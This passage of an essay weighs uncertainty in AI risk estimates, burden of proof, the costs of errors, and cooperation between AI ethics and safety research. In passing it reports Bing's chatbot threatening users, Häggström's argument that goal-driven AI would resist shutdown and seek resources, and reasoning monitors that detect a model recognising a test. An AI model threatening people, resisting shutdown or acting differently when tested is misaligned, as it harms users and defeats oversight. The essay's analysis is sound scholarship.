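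The guarantee covers only uses that resemble the tests. If the developer gives the model access to the internet, or releases a successor that can write malware, people will use the system in ways that no test sampled. The 3/n bound also applies only to what the system could do when the testers ran it, so it doesn't cover abilities it gains later.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

A threat model can cover an ability that no system has yet, but the result is usually very imprecise. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and experts put the chance of each, given the earlier ones, somewhere between 10% and 50%. These numbers are invented. The overall chance is then between

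0.1⁵ = 0.00001 and 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03,

or between 1 in 100,000 and about 1 in 32. The experts were unsure of each step by a factor of five, and they end up unsure of the whole by a factor of more than 3,000.

The full range assumes that all five estimates could be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel out, and a reasonable 90% range would run from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 300. But someone who is too pessimistic about one step is often too pessimistic about the next, so this range is probably too narrow.

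An average can hide how widely the possible values vary. If a risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, the average is about 5%, which matches neither. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates criticizes estimates of catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, for this reason. Bates calculated a best estimate of 1.6% but preferred to show the whole distribution. The distribution is better for understanding the risk, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention still needs the average, as an insurer does.

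The number of steps also affects the estimate. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give an overall chance of 11%, so an analyst can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The world would already be very different by the ninth step, and a forecaster who forgets this may set the last two figures too low.

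When a risk estimate is built from a list of possible routes to a disaster, any route missing from the list is counted as having zero probability. Suppose a developer identifies three unrelated routes, each with a 1% chance, and reports a total risk of about 3%. If the developer missed a fourth unrelated route with a 5% chance, the true risk is nearly 8%. Studying the three known routes more carefully would not reveal the mistake.

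In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp describe a possible route to catastrophe in which human rights violations weaken democracy, and governments then fail to cooperate and can no longer deal with a threat to everyone's survival. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and suspect that it gets less attention because it is harder to model. They acknowledge that confirming this suspicion would take empirical research.

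### Who has to prove what

Estimates of existential risk from AI are so uncertain that much of the argument is about who should have to justify them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) put the burden of justification on people who want governments to restrict AI. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

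An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended civilisation, but astronomers can estimate the risk of one by extrapolating from thousands of smaller impacts, because they understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither similar cases nor a reliable theory, which leaves only personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

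A forecaster's record on other questions would not be enough to decide whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who knows the true probability of every event but never reports a probability below 1%. Showing that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster would take roughly a trillion forecasts under the Brier score.

Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used several possible reference classes to estimate the probability of human extinction from AGI by 2070. The estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That spread supports the complaint that such estimates are imprecise, but Freitas Groff concludes that there is a case for concern that does not rest on speculation.

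Other critics object to the premises of research on existential risk from AI. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found that almost none discussed what an AI system posing such a risk would depend on, such as chips, investment and a favourable political climate. Many gave probabilities or dates anyway. One paper speculated that a certain kind of AI agent could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make guesses seem more authoritative than they are, and they want researchers to start from premises tied to present conditions. Müller and Spielkamp add that writers first assume AGI might arrive, then treat its arrival as settled, so nobody asks whether governments should promote or prevent it.

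These criticisms are fair for much of the theoretical literature, but they apply less well to threat models that start from a measured ability. Bareis and colleagues searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024, so their review leaves out most of the preprints and company reports in which evaluators describe tests of real models. Even in those reports, the later steps of the threat models usually rest on judgement.

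Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, draws the opposite lesson from uncertainty. His argument has three premises:

- People can build a machine far better than any human at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world.
- They could do so in the not-too-distant future.
- Unless they take care to align its goals with human values, it may pursue other goals at people's expense.

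For the first premise, Häggström argues that evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search, which is very unlikely to have found the best possible design. For the third, he argues that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, and that most goals would give a machine reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. He admits that this last part is not proven, but considers it reckless to treat uncertainty as a reason to assume safety.

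The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and mainly about slowing AI development. Häggström's premises can justify research even if nobody can quantify the risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor object to using risk estimates to justify restrictions. They favour policies that would help across a range of risk estimates and still be worthwhile if the risk were negligible. But Narayanan and Kapoor also go beyond their evidence when they say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk reliably.

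Casper and colleagues warn that demanding proof can be a way to delay action. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Companies also control much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

Demands for very strong evidence can also hurt AI ethics. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford research centre, who dismissed rules on AI discrimination because there had not been "massive evidence" of it. If AI ethics researchers hold safety arguments to a very high standard, politicians may apply the same standard to the researchers' own audits.

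Early warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels turned out to be right, so these cases can't show how often such warnings are wrong. A fair test would include false alarms. Casper and colleagues make a practical proposal that depends less on history. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is also a reason to require incident reports and independent risk assessments, because these produce evidence. None of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues compared in February 2025 fully required independent risk assessments.

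This divides the burden of proof sensibly, as long as the rules produce evidence. New York's audits of hiring software and Canada's impact assessments show that a process rule can also produce paperwork that reveals very little.

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, but it describes a partial solution, the "if-then" commitment, in which a developer states beforehand which safeguards it will add if a model reaches one of the developer's thresholds. This settles part of the argument before anyone knows the test result, unless the developer changes the threshold, as Anthropic has done.

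### The cost of being wrong

How much evidence to demand should depend on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise has probability p. On average, it is worth taking if

p × L > C, or p > C/L.

C is the cost of a false alarm, when someone takes the precaution but no harm was coming, and L is the cost of the harm when it happens and nobody took the precaution. The table uses invented figures for a delay that costs €1 million in each case.

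| | Loss if the harm occurs | Delay is worthwhile if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly stopped benefits, repaid after a month | €2 million | 50% |
| Wrongly stopped benefits, discovered after five years | €120 million | 0.8% |
| A disaster nobody can undo | €10 billion | 0.01% |

If the error is reversible, the agency could reasonably start carefully and repay people if something goes wrong. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an irreversible disaster is enough to justify the delay, because the agency would learn from the mistake too late.

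A vague threat model can still be enough to settle some decisions. The five-step example gave a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 32. A precaution that is worthwhile only if the probability exceeds 50% is not justified anywhere in this range. If the loss were €1 trillion, the threshold would be one in a million, so the precaution would be worthwhile across the whole range. For the €10 billion disaster, the threshold falls within the range, so more evidence about the weakest steps could change the decision.

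The formula is easy to abuse, because making the loss L large enough can justify almost any precaution, however unlikely the disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. Müller and Spielkamp object that a calculation that includes endless future generations will justify any present violation of rights. People who propose a precaution therefore need to defend their estimates of both the loss and its probability, and show that the precaution would work. A precaution can also do permanent damage, for example by delaying a treatment that would have saved lives.

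A reversible precaution needs less evidence than a permanent ban, and an irreversible action needs more evidence of safety beforehand. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. A provider can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers.

Both present and future harms can be reversible or irreversible. A police department can stop using face recognition, but the Tennessee grandmother arrested after a false match cannot get back her six months in detention. An error can be reversed only if someone finds it. In the table, the same wrongful benefit decisions cost 60 times as much when the agency takes five years to notice. Audits, notices and appeals reduce that time, which is a reason to have them even when nobody knows how likely an error is.

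Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, accepts that people should try to anticipate harms but says they should prioritize working out which are most likely. Ranking harms by likelihood alone would put a common inconvenience above a rare catastrophe. Salvaggio is right that predictions should be based on what present systems can do, but they have to be updated as those systems change. For example, he described the technology as "hopelessly stupid" in 2025, the year before the AI-generated proofs of 2026.

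### Working on the same problems

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) propose that ethics and safety researchers cooperate on problems they already share, without first agreeing on values. They call this "critical bridging" and contrast it with attacking the other field, ignoring it, or sharing conferences without discussing the disagreements. To find shared problems, they mapped 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers.

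AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study unsuitable benchmarks, models that nobody can explain, weak governance, and data that change after training. The last problem resembles that of applying an audit result to a new situation. When the data change, safety researchers mostly ask whether a system still performs well, while ethics researchers ask whether it is still fair, and one experiment could measure both.

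Each field also has methods the other lacks. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, a practice Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost completely absent from safety research. Those people might identify ways the system could cause harm that a threat model has left out. Safety researchers can monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and an auditor of hiring software could use the same methods to check whether the model has recognised that it is being tested.

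The map is a rough guide, partly because one of the two researchers labelled all the papers from their titles and abstracts. The language of the two fields has become more similar, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. They also deliberately leave out conflicts over money, political values and worldviews, which may cause much of the hostility.

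Häggström likewise wants the two fields to unite, in his case against people who want AI companies to develop AI quickly with few restrictions. He cites two preliminary studies of the complaint that AI safety takes attention from present harms. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023, after open letters about extinction had made news, though growing interest in all of AI could easily explain this. In the other, an experiment, people who first read about safety concerns became more supportive of work on ethics problems. Neither study rules out competition for grants or researchers, but together they are some evidence that attention to one field need not come at the other's expense.

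Ethics and safety researchers can study the same problem and still recommend different measures. Publishing a model's weights helps outside auditors examine it, but also helps criminals remove its safeguards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers tend to discuss open weights as a question of accountability, while safety papers tend to discuss them as a question of misuse. They do not say how to choose when the two fields recommend incompatible measures.
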